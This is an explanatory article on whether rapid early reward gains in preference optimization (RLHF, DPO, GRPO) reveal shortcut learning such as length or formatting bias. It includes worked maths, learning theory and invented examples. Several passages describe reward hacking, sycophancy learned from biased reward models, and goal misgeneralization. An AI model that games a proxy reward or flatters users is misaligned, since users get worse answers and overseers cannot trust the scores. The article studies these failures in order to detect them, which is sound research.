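# Do rapid early reward gains show that a policy has learned a shortcut feature?

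## What a reward curve measures and what counts as a shortcut

Preference optimization trains language models on comparisons. A person or another AI model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to answer in the preferred way. Developers apply it after a model has learned to write from large amounts of text, partly because judges can often compare two answers more easily than they can write a good one. During a run, the training software plots a score that represents how well the model satisfies those preferences. The score often climbs steeply early in the run.

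A rapid early rise in reward may mean that the model has learned a superficial feature that the judges happened to favour, such as longer answers or more bullet points, because neural networks tend to fit simple features before complex ones. It may also mean that the answers quickly got better. To tell these apart, we need to be clear about what the score measures and what makes a feature superficial.

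### From preference pairs to a reward curve

The *policy* is the language model being trained. It defines a probability distribution over responses y for each prompt x. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the starting model, used to measure how far the policy has drifted. Each data item contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

The classical method begins by fitting a reward model, usually a language model with an added layer that outputs one number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

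P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted chance that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With equal rewards it is 50%, and the higher-reward answer has about a 73% chance with a gap of 1 and about 95% with a gap of 3. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding five points to every answer to one prompt changes no predicted choice. The height of a reward curve means nothing by itself, and researchers often shift the curve so that the starting policy scores zero.

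Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the probability of responses that scored well. The objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's, and it is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty exists because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those in its training data.

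Two algorithms dominate this stage. With PPO (proximal policy optimization), developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, puts the penalty in the loss. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO therefore doesn't need the second large network that PPO uses to estimate how much reward to expect. In practice, developers often leave out the penalty. The documentation for Hugging Face's open-source *GRPO Trainer* describes this as common practice, and the tool sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero by default. The tool then doesn't record KL divergence either, so a developer can see how fast reward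 rose per training step but not how far the policy moved.

In both cases the main plot is the *reward curve*, which shows the mean *proxy reward* of the policy's own recent responses against training steps or KL divergence. The proxy reward is a score from a reward model, an AI judge or an automatic checker. The *early reward slope* is how fast the curve rises at the start.

### DPO and its implicit reward

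Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the KL-penalized objective above, which has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best policy, π_ref the reference policy, and Z(x) a factor that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

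r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) at reasonable cost, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one response's reward from another's. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities under the two policies, for the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l:

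loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The quantity β log(π / π_ref) is the *implicit reward*. It is positive when the policy makes a response more likely than the reference policy does, and negative when it makes the response less likely.

For a DPO run, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* logs the *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, and the *reward margin*, the average gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. If the policy begins as a copy of the reference policy, every implicit reward starts at zero, and so does the margin. In ordinary DPO the policy trains on stored pairs and writes no responses during training, so a steep rise in either statistic is measured on text that other models or people wrote earlier.

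The margin also doesn't show which response's reward changed. If the chosen response has an implicit reward of 1.5 and the rejected response has −1.5, the margin is 3. It is also 3 when the rewards are −1 and −4, although the policy has then made the chosen response less likely than before. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing the rejected response. This can hurt performance. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for agents that operate software tools and found that a positive reward on the chosen response was a better guide to a good checkpoint than margin or accuracy. One configuration overfitted so badly that its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01.

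### Why none of these is true quality

*True quality* is what developers want the proxy reward to measure, and they can only estimate it with a separate evaluation that they trust. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and defined its "gold" score as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which were used to train smaller proxy models. When the researchers optimized policies against the proxies, both scores rose at first, but the gold score later fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), likewise describes high proxy reward early in training as a correlate of true quality. The later phase is *reward hacking*, in which proxy reward rises through behaviour that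 leaves true quality flat or makes it worse.

The proxy fails later because optimization changes the outputs it has to score. If the policy begins to write in lengths, styles or formats that were rare in the comparison data, the reward model may have to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a second layer of generalization on top of the language model's own. The amount of preference data also limits the gain in true reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved for a simplified model that this gain cannot exceed roughly a constant times the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. K is the allowed KL divergence from the reference policy, and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise this limit, whatever the proxy reward does.

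Reward accuracy has a different weakness because it is measured on stored pairs of responses, which the policy might almost never write. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) require an evaluation to follow the judges' preferences and to weight responses by how often the model produces them. They proved that only forms of *win rate*, which measures how often the model's responses beat those of a chosen opponent, meet both conditions. Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second. Mean reward over the policy's own responses does correspond to a form of win rate if the judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward is the one that determines their choice probabilities. In experiments, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found little to no correlation between reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and a close variant, SLiC (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model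 Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*).

The start of a run is a partial exception. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) examined a related statistic, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability, without dividing by the reference policy. Ranking accuracy correlated strongly with win rate as long as the model stayed close to the reference model. An early rise in accuracy may therefore deserve more trust than a late one, though most of the finished models in that study still ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly.

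### Shortcut features, easy and hard

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) explains shortcuts with a toy task in which a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed. It had learned to use location, whereas people would use shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favours one of these rules over the others, and the paper says that which one counts as the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

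The same idea applies to preferences. A *shortcut feature* is a property of responses that predicts reward in training but is not part of what developers want the reward to measure, while a *core feature* is part of it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses this in a formula that splits the reward into a true component and a spurious one. In this formula, if the two components are less correlated in deployment than in the preference data, optimization can shift probability towards responses that are high in the spurious component but no more acceptable to users.

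Response length is a clear example of a shortcut feature. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) report in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen responses in a dialogue dataset from Anthropic average 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words), while rejected ones average 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Length therefore weakly predicts which response was chosen, but nobody wants length for its own sake, and padding a good answer with repetition doesn't improve it. When a longer answer is better because it includes a step the reader needed, the core feature is completeness, and length only accompanies it.

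Clear formatting is harder to classify. Numbered steps make assembly instructions easier to follow, so readers are right to reward them. But Park and colleagues also observe that users often rate a well-formatted, eloquent answer more highly even when it is less helpful. The same feature can therefore be core on one prompt and a shortcut on another.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) proposes testing whether the reward model still prefers the chosen response after it is rewritten to keep the content but remove the surface polish. If the preference holds, the response's better formatting is considered harmless. This test detects reliance on formatting well enough, but it cannot establish that the reliance is wrong. A careful human would also rate assembly instructions lower if the steps were run together into one paragraph. Someone has to decide beforehand how much good formatting should be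 worth on a given kind of prompt, and only the reward beyond that amount comes from a shortcut. Two reasonable developers could choose different amounts and disagree about whether the policy from the same run had learned a shortcut.

### Where a shortcut can sit

A shortcut may already be in the reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of training data in which the chosen responses mostly agree with the user. A reward model fitted to such data favours agreement, and ranks pairs wrongly when the better response disagrees. A policy trained against it becomes sycophantic by correctly optimising the reward it is given. Because the fault exists before the policy is trained, developers could find it by testing the reward model first.

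The shortcut may instead lie in how the policy generalizes, even when the reward is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe systems that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations although their designers specified the right one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a video-game example in which an agent received reward if and only if it collected a coin, but learned to go to the end of the level because the two nearly always coincided in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces such failures to training situations that never separate the intended goal from other goals. The same could happen to a language model if the reward were perfectly accurate but the user happened to be right in every training prompt, since a policy that always agrees would earn as much reward as one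 that checks the facts.

The training curve can look the same in both cases, but different tests expose the fault. If the two sycophantic policies are given new prompts from users who are wrong, the accurate reward falls for the policy that misgeneralized. The biased reward model still scores the other policy highly, so only a separate evaluation of true quality reveals the problem.

DPO blurs this distinction because the policy defines its own implicit reward. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit reward and length on the training preference pairs, but on responses that the trained policies wrote themselves, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in implicit reward. A developer who examined only the training pairs would have seen almost no sign of the length bias.

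### Three claims about early gains

The inference from a steep curve to a shortcut runs together three claims:

- Claim A: networks learn shortcut features fast.
- Claim B: what networks learn fast is a shortcut feature.
- Claim C: a steep reward curve reveals that the policy has learned a shortcut feature.

Claim A does not imply claim B, because core features can also be simple. Examples include replying in the language of the prompt and stopping when the answer is complete. A policy that starts out bad at these things can improve quickly and legitimately by learning them.

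Claim C needs more than claim B, because a reward curve adds up the effects of everything the policy has learned, and the scale of that sum is arbitrary. For example, GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards within each group, so with no KL penalty, multiplying every reward by ten makes the curve ten times as steep but doesn't change the updates or the behaviour the policy learns. A policy can also learn a shortcut while reward rises slowly, if the shortcut contributes little to the average reward or is learned late.

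Asking how much a steep start reveals is like asking how much a diagnostic test reveals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of 1,000 comparable runs learn a shortcut. Suppose also that, under a fixed threshold for "steep", reward rises steeply in 80% of the runs that learn a shortcut and 60% of those that don't.

| | Steep start | Gentle start | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned a shortcut | 240 | 60 | 300 |
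| Learned no shortcut | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Of the 660 runs with a steep start, 240 (36%) learned a shortcut, compared with 30% of all runs. Claim A holds fairly well in this example, since four in five shortcut runs start steeply, but a steep start raises the probability of a shortcut by only six percentage points. A gentle start is more informative because it lowers the probability to 60 in 340, or about 18%.

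Strengthening claim A does little to support claim C. Even if every run with a shortcut rose steeply, only 300 of the 720 steep runs, or 42%, would have a shortcut. Claim C depends far more on the share of shortcut-free runs that rise steeply. If that share fell from 60% to 10% and the other numbers kept their original values, a steep start would raise the probability of a shortcut to 77%.

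## Why networks learn simple features first

Claim A, that networks learn shortcut features fast, rests on the broader and much better supported claim that networks trained by gradient descent learn simple features fast. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this, with different definitions of "simple" and different predictions about whether networks learn complex features late or never. Most of the evidence comes from supervised learning, where a network fits a fixed set of labels. Reward models and DPO fit stored comparisons in much the same way, so the theory applies to them more directly than to PPO and GRPO, where the policy keeps producing new responses to learn from.

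### Spectral bias

A function has low frequency if its output changes gradually as the input changes, and high frequency if it flips back and forth between nearby inputs. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit the low-frequency parts of a function first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this by training a six-layer network on the sum of ten sine waves. The network learned the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones. It did so even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as large as the lowest-frequency one, although fitting the large wave first would have removed more of the error.

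A simplified model explains the order. Near its starting weights, a very wide network behaves almost as if its outputs were a linear function of its weights. If training minimizes squared error, one step of gradient descent changes the list of errors on the training examples, e, like this:

e(t + 1) = e(t) − η K e(t)

Here η is the learning rate and K is a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. Each entry of K gives how much a correction on one training example also changes the output on another. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the examples, called modes, which shrink independently of one another. A mode with eigenvalue λ keeps a fraction 1 − ηλ of its error at each step, so the fraction left after t steps is

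(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ exp(−ηλt)

A mode's eigenvalue λ is large when correcting one example also helps with many others that need the same correction. Fitting 90% of a mode takes about 2.3 / (ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.01, that is about 230 steps for a mode with λ = 1 and 2,300 for one with λ = 0.1.

| Training steps | Share of fast mode fitted (λ = 1) | Share of slow mode fitted (λ = 0.1) |
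|---|---|---|
| 23 | 21% | 2% |
| 230 | 90% | 21% |
| 2,300 | over 99.99% | 90% |

Even in this simple model, however, a steep early drop in the loss can come mainly from the slow mode, the feature that takes longer to learn. At the start, each mode lowers the squared error at a rate proportional to λ times the square of that mode's initial error. If the slow mode has a tenth of the fast mode's λ but four times its initial error, it initially lowers the loss 1.6 times as fast (0.1 × 4² = 1.6).

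Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this result for two-layer networks of large but finite width trained on squared error. They also showed that when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, networks learn low-degree polynomials faster than high-degree ones. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured the same bias in modern image classifiers. They found that changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class.

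One could apply this to preference training, because changing one word of an answer barely affects its length, whereas inserting "not" can make a correct answer wrong. Measured on the raw text, length looks like a low-frequency feature and correctness like a high-frequency one.

But a low-frequency feature isn't necessarily a shortcut, as another experiment by Rahaman and colleagues shows. They trained networks to tell apart two classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, after adding wave-like noise to the targets. When the noise had a high frequency, the network fitted the true labels first. Its error against them was lowest at around step 200, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. When the noise had a low frequency, the network fitted it readily and did worse on the true labels. The bias toward low frequencies was the same in both cases, but with high-frequency noise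 the early gains came from the core feature.

### Simplicity bias

In the two-mode example, the network eventually fits the slow mode. In more serious cases of simplicity bias, even a fully trained network does not use the complex feature.

The standard demonstration comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They made 50,000 training images by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The researchers trained four widely used image architectures on these images, then replaced either the digit or the photograph with one from a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digit reduced accuracy to chance, while replacing the photograph hardly changed the predictions. The networks had ignored the photographs,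 even though one of the four architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

As in the stars and moons example, whether the networks took a shortcut depends on the intended task. Shah and colleagues define simplicity independently of that intent. In their synthetic datasets, a feature is simpler if a classifier can make the best use of it with fewer straight pieces in its decision boundary. The simplest feature needs one piece, while a feature whose classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

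The researchers also tested whether networks would switch to complex features that predicted the label better. In one dataset, the simple feature could predict the label with at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could predict it perfectly. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Their accuracy on the training data was at least 98%, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning a complex feature that predicted them. Trying different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings didn't help. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kinds of networks reached 100% accuracy. If preference training behaves similarly, a policy could keep using a shortcut even when the core feature would earn more reward.

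Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that, under certain conditions, a very wide network with one hidden layer ends up using only one feature if a straight cut on that feature separates the classes, however many complex features also predict the label. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the digit-and-photograph experiment with Muon, a newer training algorithm, and found that it didn't lead the network to use the photographs either. Yunis then trained a series of networks, preventing each one from using the weight directions that had mattered most in the earlier ones. Swapping the photographs caused almost no errors in the first networks but led to error rates above 60% in later ones. Forcing the later networks off the easy feature also led them to make more mistakes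 on ordinary test images.

The bias toward simple features can also strengthen late in training. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*) proved that when a two-layer network starts from small weights, its units line up along a few directions early in training. For one family of datasets, they also showed that the bias gets stronger later, as the loss approaches zero. They suggest that features from the middle of training may therefore transfer better to new situations. If this holds for language models, a policy's reliance on a shortcut could keep growing long after reward stops rising steeply.

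### Gradient starvation

A network might never learn a complex feature if a simple one uses up the training signal. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for this, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

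With two classes, this loss depends on the margin m, which measures how strongly the network favours the correct class. The example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

Under cross-entropy, the weight on an example's gradient is 0.5 when the network has no preference and about 0.05 when the margin is 3. Once a simple feature has raised an example's margin to 3, the example provides less than a tenth of its original gradient, so it contributes little to learning a complex feature that would also have classified it correctly. Learning the simple feature can therefore slow learning of the complex one, whereas in the linearized model with squared error, the fast mode has no effect on how quickly the slow one shrinks.

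Pezeshki and colleagues proved that in a linearized network with two classes and two coupled features of different strengths, strengthening the stronger feature makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one. In another example, they classified points on a plane. When a small shift made the two classes separable by a straight line, a network with 500 hidden units made almost no use of the points' vertical position. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore its use. They add that ignoring weaker features can protect the network from overfitting if the dominant feature is just as reliable in new data.

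The DPO loss has the same logistic form. *InfoPO* (2025) shows that each pair's gradient has a weight of σ(−m), where m is now that pair's reward margin. Once a policy has learned to favour long answers, it learns less about accuracy from pairs in which the longer answer won, because those pairs have larger margins and therefore smaller weights.

Pairs in which the shorter answer won have the opposite effect. If the policy gets such a pair wrong by a margin of 3, the pair's weight is 0.95, about 20 times that of a pair it gets right by the same margin. Shorter answers probably won often in the Anthropic dialogue data that Park and colleagues examined, since the chosen responses were only slightly longer on average. Starvation should be weaker on data like this than on the digit-and-photograph images, where the digit always predicted the label. But it may not disappear, because a network can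 memorize exceptions, as seems to have happened with the 95% feature.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the same term differently, to describe groups in which every response gets the same reward, leaving the policy no difference to learn from.

### Simplicity as a compression cost

Neither spectral bias nor gradient starvation predicts how much evidence it would take for a network to give up a simple feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an answer based on the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that allows the shortest complete description of the data. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly:

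total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label caused by the rule's imperfect predictions. A simple rule has a small L. A more accurate rule has a smaller D, and this matters more as the dataset grows. The following example uses invented numbers:

| Rule | Cost of rule (L) | Extra cost per label (D) | Cheapest when N is |
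|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 bits | 0.5 bits | below 2,500 |
| Core feature | 1,100 bits | 0.1 bits | 2,500 to 50,000 |
| Complex shortcut | 5,100 bits | 0.02 bits | above 50,000 |

With 1,000 examples, the core feature needs 400 fewer bits for corrections than the simple shortcut, but its rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. The totals are equal at 2,500 examples, and with more data the core feature needs fewer bits overall. Beyond 50,000 examples, the lowest total comes from a different shortcut, which is complicated but predicts the training labels even better than the core feature does.

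Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to decide whether the handwritten digit in an image was below five. The core feature was the digit's shape, which in one version always gave the right label, while the digit's colour did so for 75% of images. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and switched to shape when trained on more.

A second version made the shortcut complex. The researchers changed some labels so that shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. They also split the images into two equal groups and reversed which colour went with which label between them, which made colour useless on its own. A small watermark at the edge of each image identified its group, so a network that memorized all 100 watermark patterns could combine watermark and colour to predict every label. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and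 on the watermarks at large ones. Across all the study's configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the theory predicts a sudden switch, and real networks moved between features gradually.

A preference dataset could contain something like the watermark. For example, two groups of annotators might have opposite tastes and write prompts in recognizably different styles. A large model with enough data might learn to identify the group from the prompt and produce the answers that group prefers. This shortcut would be complex and appear late, so neither slow early reward gains nor a large dataset would rule it out.

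The account is limited as a theory of training runs because the switching points show which feature a finished network uses, but not when the network adopted it. N counts the examples in the dataset, and the researchers trained each network until it stopped improving. The complexity of a rule is also hard to measure. Marty and colleagues estimated it by training networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label and adding up the excess loss as the amount of data grew. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Researchers can build such datasets for digits and colours, but for preferences they would need comparisons in which only helpfulness predicted the choice. The experiments also used small networks and features that researchers could separate cleanly, while length, clarity and correctness overlap in real answers.

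### Simple for which network?

Which feature counts as simple depends on the network as well as the data. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph task, varying only the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. With ReLU, the common choice, networks relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. With an activation function optimized for the photographs, networks relied on the photographs much more. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, since the networks still came to rely on the digits if training went on long enough.

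A network's starting weights also affect which features it favours. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks sometimes favour an easier feature over one that predicts the label better, and that examining an untrained network can show which features it is likely to use. According to the summary in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), when two features predict the label equally well, networks typically favour the one that a linear classifier could more easily read from their internal activity before training.

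Preference optimization starts from a language model trained on a vast amount of text. Such a model may already represent whether an answer is polite, relevant or correct in a form that is easy to extract. Reversing an answer's meaning with one "not" barely changes the text, but it may greatly change the model's internal representation. If so, the earlier argument that correctness is a high-frequency feature no longer holds. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on evidence that how easily a feature can be extracted after pretraining and how strongly the fine-tuning data supports it predict its influence on the fine-tuned model. The compression account implies the same, because a model that has already learned part of a rule needs fewer bits to describe the rest.

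*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conjectures that simplicity bias could correct mistakes in human feedback. If a model already has a good concept of what the judges meant, following that concept may be simpler than reproducing their errors. The paper cites experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, in which strong models trained on the flawed labels of weaker models became more accurate than the weaker models. This supports the conjecture when errors are scattered, but less so when they are consistent. For example, a consistent preference for longer answers is also a simple rule, and a pretrained model may learn it as easily as the concept the judges had in mind.

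The theory therefore supports claim A only for shortcuts that are simple for the network in question, and it does not support claim B. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a paper on language-model training, nearly equates the two claims. It argues that low loss on an example means the model has found the easiest available feature, even if it hasn't learned deeper ones. That may be right, but the easiest feature isn't necessarily a shortcut.

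Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features are simple. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), which analyses reasoning shortcuts in language models, explicitly assumes that shortcuts are much easier to learn than chains of causal reasoning. It argues that a model can often recover a shortcut from shallow cues, while reasoning requires it to combine several steps. This is plausible for a hard mathematics problem with a guessable answer. However, the paper measures difficulty by how many examples a network needs when it starts from random weights, whereas preference optimization starts from a pretrained model.

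## What sets the speed of early reward gains

Simplicity bias concerns the order in which a network learns features, but a reward curve shows only their combined effect. To interpret a steep start, we need to know how steep the curve should be for a given reward and reference policy, and how much of the rise comes from any one feature. We can calculate both exactly for an idealized training path that leaves out the optimizer. Real runs differ from this path, sometimes greatly, but it shows what the slope would measure if training worked perfectly.

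### The idealized path

The exact solution that DPO's derivation starts from gives one best policy for each β. With λ = 1/β, these policies form a path:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z_λ(x)

At λ = 0 the policy equals the reference policy, and as λ grows, probability moves towards responses with higher rewards. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

d log π_λ(y | x) / dλ = r(x, y) − E_λ[r]

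where E_λ is the average over responses from π_λ to the same prompt. A response therefore becomes more likely whenever its reward is above the current average.

Now let f(x, y) be any feature that a number can express, such as length in tokens, or 1 for a response with bullet points and 0 for one without. Multiplying both sides by f × π_λ and summing over all responses gives the rate at which the feature's mean changes:

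d E_λ[f] / dλ = E_λ[f × (r − E_λ[r])] = Cov_λ(f, r)

A feature spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. The reward is also a number attached to each response, and its covariance with itself is its variance, so

d E_λ[r] / dλ = Var_λ(r)

The early reward slope on this path is the variance of the reward among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Differences in average reward between prompts do not affect it. For example, if every answer to a coding question contains a code block and no answer to a history question does, a bonus for code blocks leaves the slope unchanged.

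### Plotting against KL divergence

Training steps are an arbitrary unit, so one might hope that plotting reward against KL divergence would say more about what the policy learned. On the idealized path, KL divergence grows at the rate λ × Var_λ(r). For small λ, this gives

KL ≈ λ² Var(r) / 2 and reward gain ≈ λ Var(r)

and eliminating λ leaves

reward gain ≈ √(2 × Var(r) × KL)

Dividing the two exact rates shows that reward rises by 1/λ per unit of KL divergence, which is infinite at λ = 0. Every idealized curve with some reward variance therefore starts vertical when plotted against KL divergence. Researchers often plot reward against the square root of KL divergence instead, which makes the start of the curve a straight line with slope √(2 Var(r)). This slope again depends on the reward's variance and not on where that variance comes from.

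Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a related limit on reward gains. If the reward's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no policy can gain more than √(2σ² × KL). Reward gains in real runs often follow a similar curve. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a roughly linear relationship between reward and √KL during PPO, for policies with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that the starting policy is not yet optimized for the reward, so a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion, while KL divergence grows with the square of the change. This explanation would apply equally whether the reward measured helpfulness or a shortcut feature, such as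 the number of exclamation marks.

On the idealized path, the whole reward curve, not just its early slope, depends only on how rewards are distributed among the reference policy's responses. Suppose one reward model gives two points for bullet points and another gives two points for a correct answer, and that 30% of the responses to each prompt have bullet points and 30% are correct. The two reward curves are then identical at every λ and every KL divergence, so no statistic computed from the proxy reward alone can distinguish the two cases.

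### Three worked cases

To see how much a shortcut can contribute, suppose that the reward equals a response's quality plus a bonus b if the response has some shortcut feature. A fraction p of the reference policy's responses have the feature, independently of quality. The early slope is then

Var(r) = b² p(1 − p) + Var(quality)

| | Case 1: common shortcut | Case 2: no shortcut | Case 3: rare shortcut |
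|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with the feature at the start | 30% | any | 0.1% |
| Bonus | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Variance from the feature | 0.84 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Variance from quality | 0.25 | 1.09 | 0.25 |
| Early slope | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.254 |
| Share of the slope from the feature | 77% | 0% | 1.6% |

The reward curves in cases 1 and 2 start equally steeply, although a shortcut produces most of the gain in one case and none of it in the other. This is the problem with claim C, that a steep reward curve reveals a shortcut. A policy whose answers vary widely in quality has a lot to gain from legitimate improvement, so its reward curve also rises steeply.

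Case 3 has a gentle start and the same bonus for the same kind of flaw. To follow the shortcut further, note that the odds of a response having the feature grow by a factor of e^(bλ):

p_λ / (1 − p_λ) = e^(bλ) × p / (1 − p)

If we define onset as the point where half of all responses have the feature, it occurs at λ = ln((1 − p)/p) / b. That is about 0.42 in case 1 and 3.45 in case 3, so the rare shortcut needs about eight times as large a λ to reach onset. In the table below, we assume that quality is normally distributed, so its contribution to the slope stays at 0.25.

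| λ | Case 1: responses with feature | Case 1: slope | Case 3: responses with feature | Case 3: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.09 | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.98 | 0.7% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.41 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 3.45 | 99.8% | 0.26 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 0.25 | 96% | 0.42 |

In case 3 the curve is steepest at λ = 3.45, where it rises about five times as fast as at the start. Rare shortcuts show up later in the curve than common ones, so a developer who examined only the first part would miss the rare ones.

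Whether the rare shortcut appears depends on how far the policy moves. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes an experiment with a target KL divergence of 0.1. At that divergence on the idealized path, the shortcut in case 1 would be in 49% of responses and the one in case 3 in 0.6%. The rare shortcut reaches half of responses at a KL divergence of about 4.25. The PPO runs in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* had a much weaker constraint, with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and KL divergences typically below 100.

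A rare shortcut spreads slowly only if its bonus is modest. With a bonus of about 29, a feature in 0.1% of responses would add as much to the early slope as the common shortcut in case 1, and would reach half of responses even sooner. This is one reason to worry about reward models that occasionally give extremely high scores. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), limiting KL divergence guarantees good outcomes when the reward's errors are independent and light-tailed, but not when they are heavy-tailed, which makes extreme scores more common.

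### When the feature and quality overlap

The three cases assume that the feature is independent of quality, which is rarely true of length or formatting. If the two are correlated, the slope has a third term:

Var(r) = Var(quality) + b² p(1 − p) + 2b Cov(f, quality)

There is no principled way to assign this last term to the shortcut or to quality. The overlap also means that a feature can spread without any bonus. Suppose 30% of answers are long, and long answers are on average one point better because they include more of the necessary steps. With b = 0, the share of long answers initially grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.21. It would grow just as fast if length were unrelated to quality but earned a bonus of one point. Plotting average length next to reward therefore doesn't show whether the reward model adds a bonus for length itself.

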